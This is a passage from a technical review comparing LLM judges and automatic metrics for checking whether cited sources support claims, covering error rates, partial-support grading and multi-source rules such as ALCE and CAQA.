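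Another 27% arose because the annotators had opened the whole web page, while the model received only the snippet they had copied from it. This figure may be too high. One of the paper's examples is the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The snippet mentions a possible appearance in 2026 and a campaign "24 years earlier". According to the paper, nobody could conclude from the snippet that the claim is supported, but subtracting 24 from 2026 gives 2002. The human label was therefore right, and both GPT-3.5's answer and the error analysis were wrong.

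These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced, has stayed in use longer. It combines ten datasets in which people labelled claims against documents, covering summaries, answers from search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. Nearly all the claims are unaltered model output, so the errors are ones models really make. The project keeps a public leaderboard, but a high rank there is a limited guide to how well a model will do on a particular kind of source. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) tested MiniCheck, AttrScore and the TRUE entailment model on answers with 200 human labels per dataset. MiniCheck was best on questions about scientific papers, and TRUE on Wikipedia questions and government reports.

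### Eight judges and one report

Leung and colleagues ran the most direct test of recent models on citations. They generated a long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to Antarctic penguins, with a source for each claim. They then altered about 60% of the claims in 19 ways, including wrong dates, reversed causes and links to real pages on other subjects. Onweller and colleagues' parser turned the report into 624 claim-citation pairs. Under the final labels, the source supported the claim in only 115 pairs (18.4%).

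The table lists the judges from cheapest to most expensive. F1 is for the "supported" class. The paper charts the two error rates but gives exact values for only a few. The rest can be calculated from the F1 scores, the kappas and the share of supported pairs, which together determine how many pairs each judge got wrong. GPT-5-mini, for example, correctly passed 77 pairs, wrongly passed 25 and wrongly flagged 38.

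| Judge | Relative cost | F1 | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.649 | 2.4% | 47.0% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.724 | 9.6% | 19.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.710 | 4.9% | 33.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.671 | 13.9% | 18.3% | 83.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.708 | 10.4% | 20.0% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.670 | 2.0% | 45.2% | 76.4% |
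| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.726 | 2.6% | 36.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.750 | 2.9% | 32.2% | 82.4% |

Every judge wrongly flagged a larger share of good citations than it wrongly passed of bad ones. The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest edits, such as understated numbers, and nearly all of the plain negations. GPT-4 did far worse on real search-engine output, with a 39% false acceptance rate even when given chain-of-thought prompts. The newer models are probably better, but planted errors are easier to catch than the ones a research agent makes by itself, so the 2% to 14% false acceptance rate here probably understates the rate for real reports.

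Leung and colleagues conclude that cost does not predict quality and that the judges are statistically indistinguishable on factual support, because the confidence intervals of their F1 scores all overlap. The lowest interval runs from 0.56 to 0.72 and the highest from 0.68 to 0.82. But overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equality when all the judges answered the same questions, since a paired comparison can detect much smaller differences. The most expensive judge had the highest F1 for factual support and the cheapest had the lowest, and Kendall's tau between cost and F1 is 0.36. With eight judges, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size, so the data neither establish a link with cost nor rule one out.

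The ranking also depends on the unusual mix of claims. Only 18% of pairs are supported, so even a modest false acceptance rate produces many false passes, which sharply lower the F1 scores of lenient judges. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the mix, and by that measure the three most lenient judges (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini) rank highest. GPT-5.4-mini moves from sixth place to third.

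The labels are a more serious weakness. Six models first judged every pair, and one human reviewer then checked all their decisions. The reviewer settled the 115 factual disputes (coincidentally also the number of supported pairs) and confirmed the verdict on the other 509 pairs, where the six models agreed. A reviewer who already knows that six models agree is less likely to disagree with them, and the paper reports no second reviewer.

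GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were both council members and among the models tested, so they could not be marked wrong on the 509 agreed pairs unless they changed their answers between the two runs. If they didn't, GPT-5-mini's 63 errors and Opus's 52 were all on disputed pairs, where they would have matched the reviewer 45% and 55% of the time. This is consistent with the 43% to 67% range that the paper reports for council members on those pairs. The disputed pairs are biased against council members, because a pair entered that set only if a member had dissented. They therefore do not provide a comparison independent of the council, as Leung and colleagues argue they do. GPT-5.4-mini, which was not on the council, had the highest F1 on these pairs, at 0.780, compared with 0.672 for Opus. A fair comparison would probably fall between the two sets of scores.

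Only 115 of the 624 pairs are labeled as supported, but if 40% of the claims were unaltered, about 250 should have been. Perhaps the model that wrote the report often cited pages that didn't support its claims. Or the judges may have received shortened pages, as may have happened in Onweller and colleagues' study, whose pipeline this one extends. In that case, some "unsupported" labels would be wrong, and some apparent false acceptances would be correct. All 624 pairs also come from one report, and pairs on the same topic can share a source or an ambiguity, so the intervals, which treat each pair as independent, understate the uncertainty.

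Different judges did best at deciding whether a page was relevant to the claim. GPT-5-mini had the highest F1, at 0.908, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 0.700. All eight judges marked fewer pages as relevant than were labeled relevant, partly because the relevance prompt also included a question about whether the page provided supporting information. Judges therefore disagreed about pages that were on the right subject but contradicted the claim.

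### Larger models, votes and roles

An overseer willing to spend more on better verdicts could use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared all three on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Every method received the same evidence, a mix of the fact-checkers' notes on the claim and notes on other claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

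For the vote, the same model gave five verdicts with the evidence in a different order each time, and the majority won. In the multi-role method, called a Tribunal, two roles separately propose findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation. Code confirms that the quotations appear in the evidence. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without knowing which side proposed it. Code derives the verdict from the findings that the auditor's reading confirms, or returns no verdict if there are none. The models were open and ran on a single machine.

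| Method | Correct, of 300 | Verdicts other than "not enough information" | Share of those correct | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, single judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, single judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| Gemma 4 31B, single judge | 157 | 159 | 76% | 59 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B, single judge | 99 | 79 | 72% | 18 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |
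| Qwen 3.5 9B, Tribunal alone | 164 | 166 | 78% | 111 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, Tribunal alone | 156 | 153 | 79% | 299 |

The smallest single judge was the most accurate because the larger ones answered "not enough information" far more often. If a citation checker treats any answer except "supported" as a flag, the 9B model flagged 31% of the 105 supported claims and the 27B model flagged 58%. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The fact-checkers and the 9B model accepted the claim, but the 27B and Gemma models did not. The larger models were arguably right under the AIS rule that the source must support every detail, so part of their poor score reflects the looser standard used for the labels.

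Strictness was useful when the evidence was missing. Pavlíček and colleagues removed the notes on the claim being judged and left only those on other claims. The 9B judge still reached a definite verdict on 43 claims, the 27B judge on 21, and the 9B Tribunal on 38 despite its safeguards. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both of the Tribunal's proposing roles quoted a note on an unrelated story about a prank website called React 365, and the auditor accepted it as refuting the claim. The code let the quotation through because it was genuine.

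The vote of five gained about three points over the single judge, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 6.7 points. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the single judge's otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts at a similar cost. Changing the order of the evidence changed whether the verdict was correct on 8% of claims, so neither gain is large. Across the Tribunal set-ups, replacing the single judge's verdicts with the Tribunal's also overturned about 4–5% of the verdicts that the judge had right.

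Choosing an auditor from another company did not make the errors more independent. Gemma and the 27B Qwen model were right and wrong on largely the same claims (kappa 0.78), more so than the two Qwen models of different sizes (kappa 0.52). An overseer who treats agreement between two companies' models as independent confirmation may therefore be accepting a shared mistake.

The study has limits that favour the 9B model. It developed its prompts with that model, turned off reasoning in all the models, and compressed the models to run on one machine. The evidence was also the fact-checkers' short notes, which are easier to use than web pages. A prompt adapted to the larger models might have closed the gap, but the study didn't test one.

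### What size, prompting and fine-tuning buy

In 2023, a stronger model was much more accurate. GPT-4 labelled 85% of the New Bing answers correctly, while ChatGPT averaged 55% over several prompts. In the 2026 studies, a larger model from the same family was mainly stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed fewer citations than Haiku 4.5 (2.6% against 10.4%) but wrongly flagged more (36.5% against 20.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from Flash Lite in the same way, and the Qwen models also followed this pattern. A larger model is therefore worth its higher price only if the overseer wants a stricter judge.

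Changing the prompt can also shift that balance at no extra cost per claim. Adding sub-checks is the most promising change because it raised accuracy on the fact-checking task by several points within one call, though the direct evidence comes from one model and one company's data. Voting costs five times as much for a smaller gain. A good first step is to state the rules that the typical prompt leaves out, such as whether arithmetic and obvious identifications are allowed.

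A small fine-tuned model is cheap and fast to run, and others can reproduce its results. It can perform nearly as well as a large one on familiar kinds of text, but may be less accurate on new kinds. It makes most sense for a large, steady stream of similar documents, where a few hundred human labels can be enough to test whether it works.

The choice of judge depends on the workload. Suppose a report has 1,000 citations, 800 that support their claims and 200 that don't, and the judges have the error rates in Leung and colleagues' test. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would flag 334 citations, including 181 of the 200 bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag 451, including 194 of the bad ones. With Claude, the overseer would open 117 more sources to find 13 more errors, which may be worthwhile for a medical guideline but probably isn't for a background briefing.

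## Grading partial support

The checkers described so far mostly return yes or no, and many citations fit neither answer. Suppose the sentence "The trial enrolled 200 patients and cut relapses by a third" cites a single source, which gives the enrolment but not the effect on relapses. "Supported" is wrong, but "unsupported" groups the sentence with those that cite an unrelated page.

How often citations give only partial support depends on the material. In Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines, workers graded 6,616 citations as full support, 1,445 (11%) as partial and 4,620 as none. Assessors at TREC 2024 put about a quarter of citations in the middle grade. In *WiCE* (2023), Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues checked Wikipedia sentences against the web articles they cite and found a much higher share, 55%. But they had first removed sentences that did not split into several facts and sentences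 that an entailment model judged fully supported, which left 16% of the original set. The 55% therefore applies to complicated sentences, not to Wikipedia as a whole.

### Levels and shares

The usual scheme grades support as full, partial or none, but the boundaries between these levels vary. At TREC, one missing detail was enough to lower a sentence from full to partial. In the judge prompt that Wang and colleagues used to test chunk sizes, "fully supported" can mean that the source supports most of the information, though the prompt also asks for nearly identical wording. It defines partial support as more than half of the content, but its example is a source that supports one of two key points, which is exactly half. A sentence with one unsupported detail out of ten could be partial at TREC and full under this prompt.

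A fourth level separates contradiction from missing evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used four levels to judge quotations from clinical guidelines, and the judge found a contradiction in only 2 of 7,049 claims. Contradictions are probably more common when a system writes from memory or from notes. A four-level prompt also needs a rule for mixed cases, because a claim with one supported and one contradicted detail fits two labels.

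The third approach grades each part of a sentence separately. In *WiCE*, GPT-3.5 split each sentence into sub-claims, three on average, and workers graded every sub-claim on the three-level scale. A sentence counts as supported if all its sub-claims are supported, unsupported if all are unsupported, and partially supported otherwise. This rule gives the same grade to a sentence with five of six sub-claims supported and a sentence with one of six. Reporting the share of supported sub-claims, 83% or 17%, distinguishes them.

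Splitting claims into sub-claims reduces partial support but doesn't remove it. Workers still graded 18% of the sub-claims as partially supported, and they marked about a quarter of the words in those as unsupported. If a source says only that the subway opened in 1904, the claim "The subway opened in late 1904" is one fact with one unsupported word, "late", which no useful split would isolate.

A program that grades sub-claims has to combine their scores. Kamoi and colleagues found that using the lowest score was too sensitive to single mistakes and chose the harmonic mean, which stays low if any part is low. For sub-claims scoring 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65, the harmonic mean 0.14 and the minimum 0.05. Scoring this way improved the ROC AUC of two entailment models in seven of eight comparisons across four datasets, though only four of the gains were statistically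 significant. The smaller model usually gained more, which may partly explain why other studies have found no consistent benefit from splitting claims.

Given the relevant evidence sentences, GPT-4 also judged sub-claims more accurately than whole claims (about 92% correct versus 77%). If three independent verdicts are each right 92% of the time, all three are right about 78% of the time, so whole claims may be harder only because each one requires several correct verdicts.

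### The 2024 comparison of metrics

In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (2024), Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues tested whether existing automatic metrics could tell the three levels of support apart. They used all 12,681 graded citations from Liu and colleagues' audit. To fit the metrics' input limits, they split the cited pages into chunks of at most 150 words and found the relevant chunks using the evidence sentences that workers had copied out.

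They compared nine metrics of three types. Five were entailment-based, including AutoAIS, AlignScore and two versions of SummaC. Two measured similarity. BERTScore compares a model's vectors for the words in the two texts, and BARTScore measures the probability a model assigns to the statement given the source. The other two used GPT-3.5, prompted in one case for a grade of 0, 1 or 2 and in the other for a number between 0 and 1.

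The first test was correlation with the human grades. AutoAIS did best, with a correlation of 0.64 on both Pearson, which compares raw scores, and Spearman, which compares rankings. BARTScore had nearly as high a Pearson correlation, 0.60, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.24. Both GPT-3.5 prompts had Pearson correlations of 0.10 or less.

The second test was classification. None of the entailment or similarity metrics has a category for partial support, so the researchers measured how well each score separated two levels of support at a time. The table gives ROC AUC, where 50 is no better than random guessing.

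| Metric | Full vs none | Full vs partial | Partial vs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 92.6 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| BERTScore | 91.6 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| AlignScore | 90.8 | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| BARTScore | 87.4 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| SummaC, trained version | 85.0 | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3.5, three grades | 57.8 | 52.8 | 55.5 |

Every score except GPT-3.5's separated full support from no support fairly well. The entailment models had the most trouble telling partial support from none. Given one citation of each kind, AutoAIS ranked the unsupportive one higher about a quarter of the time. BERTScore had the most trouble telling full support from partial, which makes sense because it measures similarity, and a sentence with one unsupported detail is still much like its source.

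The third test was retrieval, in which each metric ranked chunks so that those with the best support came first. The rankings were scored with nDCG, which gives more credit for good results near the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports scores for the top five chunks of 0.88 for BARTScore, 0.87 for BERTScore and 0.85 for AutoAIS. The similarity measures were slightly better at finding the passage, while AutoAIS was better at judging it, which is a reason to use different metrics for the two tasks.

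These results are dated, especially for language models, since the study tested only GPT-3.5. A user who wants three grades would also have to choose two thresholds, and the study did not test how well that would work.

### Why the middle grade is hard

NLI models label a claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral, with no label for partial support. Kamoi and colleagues point out that partially supported and unsupported claims would both be labeled neutral in ordinary NLI data. The probability of entailment doesn't measure how much of a claim is supported, because a score of 0.5 means the model gives a 50% chance that the whole claim follows from the source.

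Partially supported claims therefore receive scores all along the scale. In one case from the 2024 comparison, the source supported only the first half of the statement that love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership. The human grade was partial support, and the AutoAIS score was 0.0004. In another, the source was about carpal tunnel syndrome but didn't mention the treatments in the statement. The human grade was no support, yet the AutoAIS score was middling. Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three labels, which adds the missing category of partial support. Accuracy on whole claims rose from 75% to 79%, but they measured only how well the model separated supported claims from all others, so the result doesn't show whether it learned to distinguish partial support from none.

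A language model may choose "partial" too readily when the passage and the sentence share a topic. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes made this error at TREC, choosing partial support when the passage shared the sentence's theme but supported none of it. In 15% of the judgments made from scratch, GPT-4o chose partial and the human assessor chose none. Not all of these were the model's mistakes. One sentence claimed that Taylor Swift had become less naive and more discerning as she matured, and the passage quoted a source who called her "way less naive" now. The assessor chose "no support", but GPT-4o's "partial" looks right.

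In a yes-or-no test, the same weakness appears as false acceptance. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, frontier models accepted 40% to 63% of the legal citations that were on the right topic but made a different point. A middle label lets a judge make a milder error on such cases, but this helps only if that label doesn't count as support.

Language models may also avoid the ends of a scale in general. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that three models scoring clinical drawings from 0 to 5 moved scores toward the centre. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved it. That task involved images, so the result is only suggestive for citation checking.

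Nobody seems to have repeated the whole 2024 comparison with recent judges. The closest test is Zhang (2026), *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, which gave newer models a reference answer and a candidate answer and asked for one of three support labels. On one dataset, half the candidates were copies of the reference and the other half contained only the first half of its answers, so they counted as "partial". The table shows the share of partial candidates each judge recognised.

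| Text the judge split into facts | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate answer | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Neither (one overall judgment) | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| The reference answer | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |

Here the judges used the middle label too little. When a judge listed only the facts in the candidate, it found each of them in the reference and had no list of what was missing. Citation checking differs because a claim can leave out most of its source and still be fully supported, so the claim is the text to split. In both tasks, the same model can look good or bad at recognising partial support depending on which text it splits.

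The results also depended on what "partial" meant. The paper's author labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and called nine of the ten partial ones on this dataset "supported", because they were correct but incomplete. With these looser labels, the order of the three designs reversed for every judge. The reversal is weak evidence about which design is better, because the differences were only a few rows out of 60 and the labels came from one person.

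### How the counting rule changes the score

Suppose four of an answer's ten citations give full support, four give partial support and two give none. If partial support counts as nothing, the answer scores 40%. If it counts as half, as it does at TREC, the score is (4 + 4 × 0.5)/10, or 60%. If it counts as full support, the score is 80%. The half-weight score is always the average of the other two.

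The share of sub-claims supported can give yet another score. If each of the ten sentences has three facts and each partial citation supports two of them, the share is 20/30, or 67%. If each supports only one, it is 16/30, or 53%. Counting partial support as half gives 60% in both cases.

Published studies use all of these rules. Onweller and colleagues' fact check gives no credit for an incomplete match. *InsightRAG* (2026), which describes a system that writes scientific surveys, uses a judge with three labels but combines full and partial support in its reported "Supported" rate. That rate and Onweller and colleagues' percentages therefore measure different quantities.

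The rule for partial support can also change which system scores higher. *Verifiable by Construction* measured support among claims that each model had backed with an accurate quotation. The quotation fully supported 37.8% of these claims for Claude Opus 5 and 44.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so Haiku scores higher if only full support counts. Opus scores higher if partial support counts in full, by 99.7% to 83.1%, or at half weight, by 69% to 64%.

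A judge that grades too many citations as partial distorts the score by a different amount under each rule. Suppose it marks as partial 10% of the citations that give full support and 40% of those that give none, and makes no other errors. In a large set of citations with the same mix as the ten above, it would report 36% full, 52% partial and 12% none.

| Rule | Human grades | Grades from the leaning judge |
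|---|---|---|
| Only full support counts | 40% | 36% |
| Partial support counts half | 60% | 62% |
| Partial support counts in full | 80% | 88% |

Counting partial support as half hides most of the judge's error, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction in which people grade a sample and the researcher records how often the judge gives each label for each human grade. In the example, the judge labels 60% of the true "none" cases correctly, so a reported 12% means 12/0.6, or 20%. It labels 90% of the true "full" cases correctly, so a reported 36% means 36/0.9, or 40%. The remaining 40% is partial. The correction needs enough human grades to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of error, and it works only if the judge errs at the same rates on the new material as on the sample.

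### Strict or graded counting

The argument for strict counting is that one unsupported detail can mislead a reader. If source 1 supports the enrolment but not the fall in relapses, the unsupported claim is the one a doctor would act on. Half credit treats the two facts as equally important, and lenient counting passes the whole sentence. AIS also uses strict counting.

The weakness of sentence-level scoring is that the score depends on how a system divides its sentences. If a supported sentence and an unsupported sentence that cite the same source are joined with "and", the score falls from 50% to 0% under strict counting, stays at 50% when partial support gets half weight, and rises to 100% under lenient counting. A system could therefore improve its lenient score by attaching an easy fact to every doubtful one, which is a good reason not to use lenient counting as a measure of quality.

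Graded counting helps an editor choose a repair, whereas a strict score gives zero to unsupported, partially supported and contradicted sentences alike. An unsupported sentence needs a new source or deletion. With partial support, the editor may only have to cut a detail or add a second citation, and with a contradiction, the editor has to rewrite the claim.

An overseer can have both by splitting the claim, passing it only if every part has support, and keeping the verdicts on the parts for whoever repairs it. Splitting produces more false flags, as the earlier calculation showed, so it works best where a missed error is worse than an unnecessary review. Researchers who publish a single percentage should also define each level and publish the number of citations at each one. Readers need those counts to work out all three scores and can't recover them from one score.

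## Combining evidence from several sources

A claim may need several sources to support it. For example, in "The trial enrolled 200 patients and cut relapses by a third [1][2]", source 1 might give only the enrolment and source 2 only the relapse rates. A checker that compares each source with the whole sentence would then find only partial support in each. To accept the sentence, as a reader would, the checker has to combine the sources, and each way of combining them leads to different mistakes.

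### Joining, separate judging and sub-claims

The program can join all the cited texts into one premise and ask for a single verdict. The trial sentence then passes. It would also pass if source 1 gave the relapse rate among controls and source 2 the rate among treated patients, because the premise would contain both numbers. However, two web pages of 2,000 words each are too long for the T5-11B entailment model, and cutting them to fit may remove the evidence. Recent language models can process both pages, but they still have to find two facts among a lot of irrelevant text. Joining can also combine sources that don't belong together. If source 2 describes a different trial, the joined text still mentions 200 patients and a fall of a third, and the model has to detect the mismatch.

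Judging each source separately and keeping the highest score avoids the length problem and prevents an irrelevant source from affecting how the model judges a good one. But the trial sentence fails under this method. Each extra source also gives an unsupported sentence another chance to pass, as does each extra piece when a long source is split.

A program can also split the sentence into sub-claims and check each one against the source that best supports it. Source 1 then supports the enrolment, source 2 supports the fall in relapses, and the sentence passes. This method fails when a single fact is spread over two sources, as with the separate relapse rates. It also passes the sentence when the sources describe different trials, since no step checks that the sub-claims are about the same trial.

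Sources that disagree are a problem for all three methods. Suppose source 3 reports on the same trial and finds no difference in relapses. Judging each source separately gives one entailment and one contradiction. An overseer would want to know about that disagreement, but keeping only the highest score discards the contradiction, as does taking the best source for each sub-claim. Joining the sources requires one verdict on a text that both supports and contradicts the claim, a case that the usual instructions don't cover and none of the studies below tests.

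### Recall and precision in ALCE

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen et al., 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores cited answers automatically. ALCE joins the passages cited for a sentence into one premise, then uses a T5-11B entailment model from the *TRUE* project to check whether that premise supports the sentence. It keeps the premise short by limiting systems to 100-word passages and three citations per sentence. Each passage keeps its title, which helps the model identify whether two passages are about the same thing.

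Let C be the set of passages that sentence s cites, and let φ(premise, s) be 1 if the model finds that the premise entails s and 0 if not. Then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined, s) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation recall is the average over the answer's sentences. For precision, a citation c is "irrelevant" if it fails to support the sentence alone and the others manage without it:

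φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

Citation precision is the average over all the answer's citations.

In the trial example, the two sources together entail the sentence, so recall is 1. Neither entails it alone, so if either one is removed, the sentence is no longer entailed. Both citations therefore count, and precision is 2/2. If a third citation is added to a review article that doesn't mention the trial, recall is still 1. Precision falls to 2/3, because the review doesn't entail the sentence and the other two sources entail it without the review.

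The rule gives credit to a source that is needed to support the sentence but not enough on its own, which judging each source separately cannot do. It also accepts two sources that each support the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues intended this because people often cite extra sources for important claims such as medical advice.

The precision rule tests the removal of one citation at a time, so it cannot detect when one of two overlapping sources has to stay. Suppose the sentence cites sources 1 and 2, which together entail it, and source 4, which repeats the relapse rates from source 2. Sources 1 and 4 entail the sentence without source 2, so the rule marks source 2 as irrelevant. It also marks source 4 as irrelevant, because sources 1 and 2 are enough. Precision is 1/3, and an editor who deleted both "irrelevant" citations would be left with source 1, which doesn't support the sentence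 on its own.

*ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes scoring citations against the smaller claims within a sentence, gives a simpler example of failure from ALCE's data. One citation supported both claims in a sentence, and another supported only one of them. ALCE marked the second citation as redundant, although it was reasonable.

The table compares ALCE's rule with two others on the trial sentence. In their audit, Liu and colleagues counted a partly supporting source only if the sources together fully supported the sentence and none did so alone. The annotators who checked ALCE counted any source that gave at least partial support, provided the sources together gave full support.

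| Citations on the trial sentence | ALCE | Audit | ALCE's annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources 1 and 2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| The same, plus an irrelevant review | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sources 1 and 2, plus one that repeats source 2's rates | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Source 2, plus one that supports the whole sentence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Source 1 alone | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |

The annotators' rule seems the most sensible for an overseer, who loses little when a source confirms only part of a sentence. But to apply it, a program needs a model that recognises partial support. Gao and colleagues tried prompting ChatGPT for this and got poor results. The last row shows that under all three rules, an answer that leaves out a necessary source loses both recall and the precision of the source it did cite.

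ALCE's judgments matched its annotators' in 85.1% of cases for recall (kappa 0.698) and 77.6% for precision (kappa 0.525). The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant. A perfect entailment model would not remove this disagreement, because the two rules give different answers in the third and fourth rows of the table.

The choice of rule can change comparisons between systems. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored seven prompted models with ALCE's measures and with a revised version of them. For every model, recall differed by less than five points between the two versions, but precision was 9 to 33 points higher with the revised one. GPT-3.5 moved from last place in precision, at 39.5%, to fourth, at 72.3%.

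ALCE's scores can also mislead when a system is tuned to them. In one set-up, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the program kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On questions with several short answers, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points, but recall as judged by human annotators rose by only 4.6. An even easier method, returning the top search result as the answer and citing it, scored 99.4% on both recall and precision, which is why ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

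### Test cases from a knowledge graph

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* introduces CAQA, a benchmark that separates sentences that need several sources from those that need one, which ALCE's human check does not do. Its cases are generated from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Rick Scott, place of birth, Bloomington).

The program starts with existing questions that come with an answer and a query for finding it in the graph. It adds conditions to many of the queries, so that answering takes several triples, and retrieves the triples that match. It then makes evidence of four categories:

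- Supportive evidence contains all the triples.
- Partially supportive evidence lacks some of them.
- Contradictory evidence has the answer replaced with something else of the same type.
- Irrelevant evidence consists of other triples that share only the starting subject.

ChatGPT turns the triples into sentences and the answer into a full statement. This gives 161,174 labelled cases without any human annotation.

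CAQA also labels each case by how its facts combine. A union joins independent facts, such as the birthplaces of two men named Rick Scott. An intersection involves facts that share an entity, such as a university that both Rick Scott and Sharice Davids attended. A concatenation links facts in a chain, such as that Scott was born in Bloomington and that Bloomington is the capital of McLean County. The trial sentence is closest to an intersection, because both of its facts concern the same trial.

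The table shows micro-F1, which here is close to the share of cases labelled correctly. The prompts for the first four models included one example of each category. The last model was fine-tuned on CAQA's training set.

| Judge | Single source | Union | Intersection | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.745 | 0.559 | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.529 | 0.449 | 0.559 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.635 | 0.592 | 0.626 | 0.608 |
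| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.626 | 0.589 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.937 | 0.852 |

The two GPT models lost 17 to 28 points when a case required several facts, while the two large open models lost at most four. The paper says most judges other than the GPT models have trouble combining several pieces of evidence, but these results show the opposite.

Combining sources may not explain the whole GPT drop. The researchers tested the GPT models on only 3,000 cases to save money. Partially supportive cases should also come only from questions with several facts, because under its stated rules the generator deletes nothing from one-fact questions. That category was the hardest for all four prompted judges in the table, and the best F1 on it was GPT-4's 0.52. Judges often labelled such cases supportive because the evidence and the answer shared keywords. The breakdown may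 also contain errors, because weighting the fine-tuned models' scores by the published number of test cases of each kind gives 2 to 3 points less than their reported overall scores.

Fine-tuning raised F1 above 0.9 in all four categories, but little of this improvement carried over to real output. The researchers hand-labelled 215 ALCE cases with the same four categories. After fine-tuning, Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, scored 0.93 on CAQA but 0.38 on the ALCE cases. AttrScore, trained on other data, scored 0.36 on them. Further training on a few ALCE cases raised Vicuna's score to 0.52.

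CAQA's evidence explains much of the fall. A typical citation is about 25 tokens long, compared with 100 words for an ALCE passage, and contains little besides the relevant facts. In the paper's example, ChatGPT writes up all the triples as one connected passage. CAQA therefore tests whether a judge can combine facts within a short text, but a checker for real citations must also work out whether two separately written documents refer to the same person or trial.

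The paper also tests judging each sub-claim separately. In 200 partially supportive cases, human annotators found that the evidence supported 58% of the sub-claims. GPT-4 accepted 84%, and the models fine-tuned on CAQA accepted 18% to 19%. Splitting a sentence this way lets several sources support it together, but a lenient judge will also accept many sub-claims that the evidence doesn't support.

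### Ranking evidence that works only together

A program that cannot fit all the sources into one premise may first use a model to select the best sentences from each. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, tested how well different models do this. They took 1,000 claims from three datasets, including FEVER and *WiCE*, and had each model rank the candidate sentences so that a reader going down the list would reach enough evidence as early as possible. If the reader needs at least m sentences and has enough after reading n, the score is

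1 / (n − m + 1)

If a reader needs two sentences and the second of them is ranked third, the score is 1/(3 − 2 + 1), or 0.5. A score of 1 means the reader doesn't have to read any unneeded sentences. The table shows average scores by the number of sentences needed.

| Method | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned NLI model | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of text vectors | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
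| GPT-4o, choosing one sentence at a time | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The NLI model was adequate when one sentence was enough evidence and almost useless when several were needed. A score of 0.12 corresponds to reading about seven unnecessary sentences. Alt and colleagues suggest that the model scores a sentence with half of the evidence about the same as a neutral sentence. The 2024 comparison of metrics also found that entailment models had the most trouble telling partial support from none. Vector similarity did better because a sentence with half of the evidence still resembles the claim.

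Longer candidate lists probably cause part of the decline from left to right. Claims that need one sentence come mostly from FEVER, which has about 13 candidates per claim, while the other two datasets have 34 and 42. But list length doesn't explain why the NLI model did worse than simple similarity on the same claims. A checker that uses an NLI model to pick passages before joining them may therefore discard the second source before it reaches the judge.

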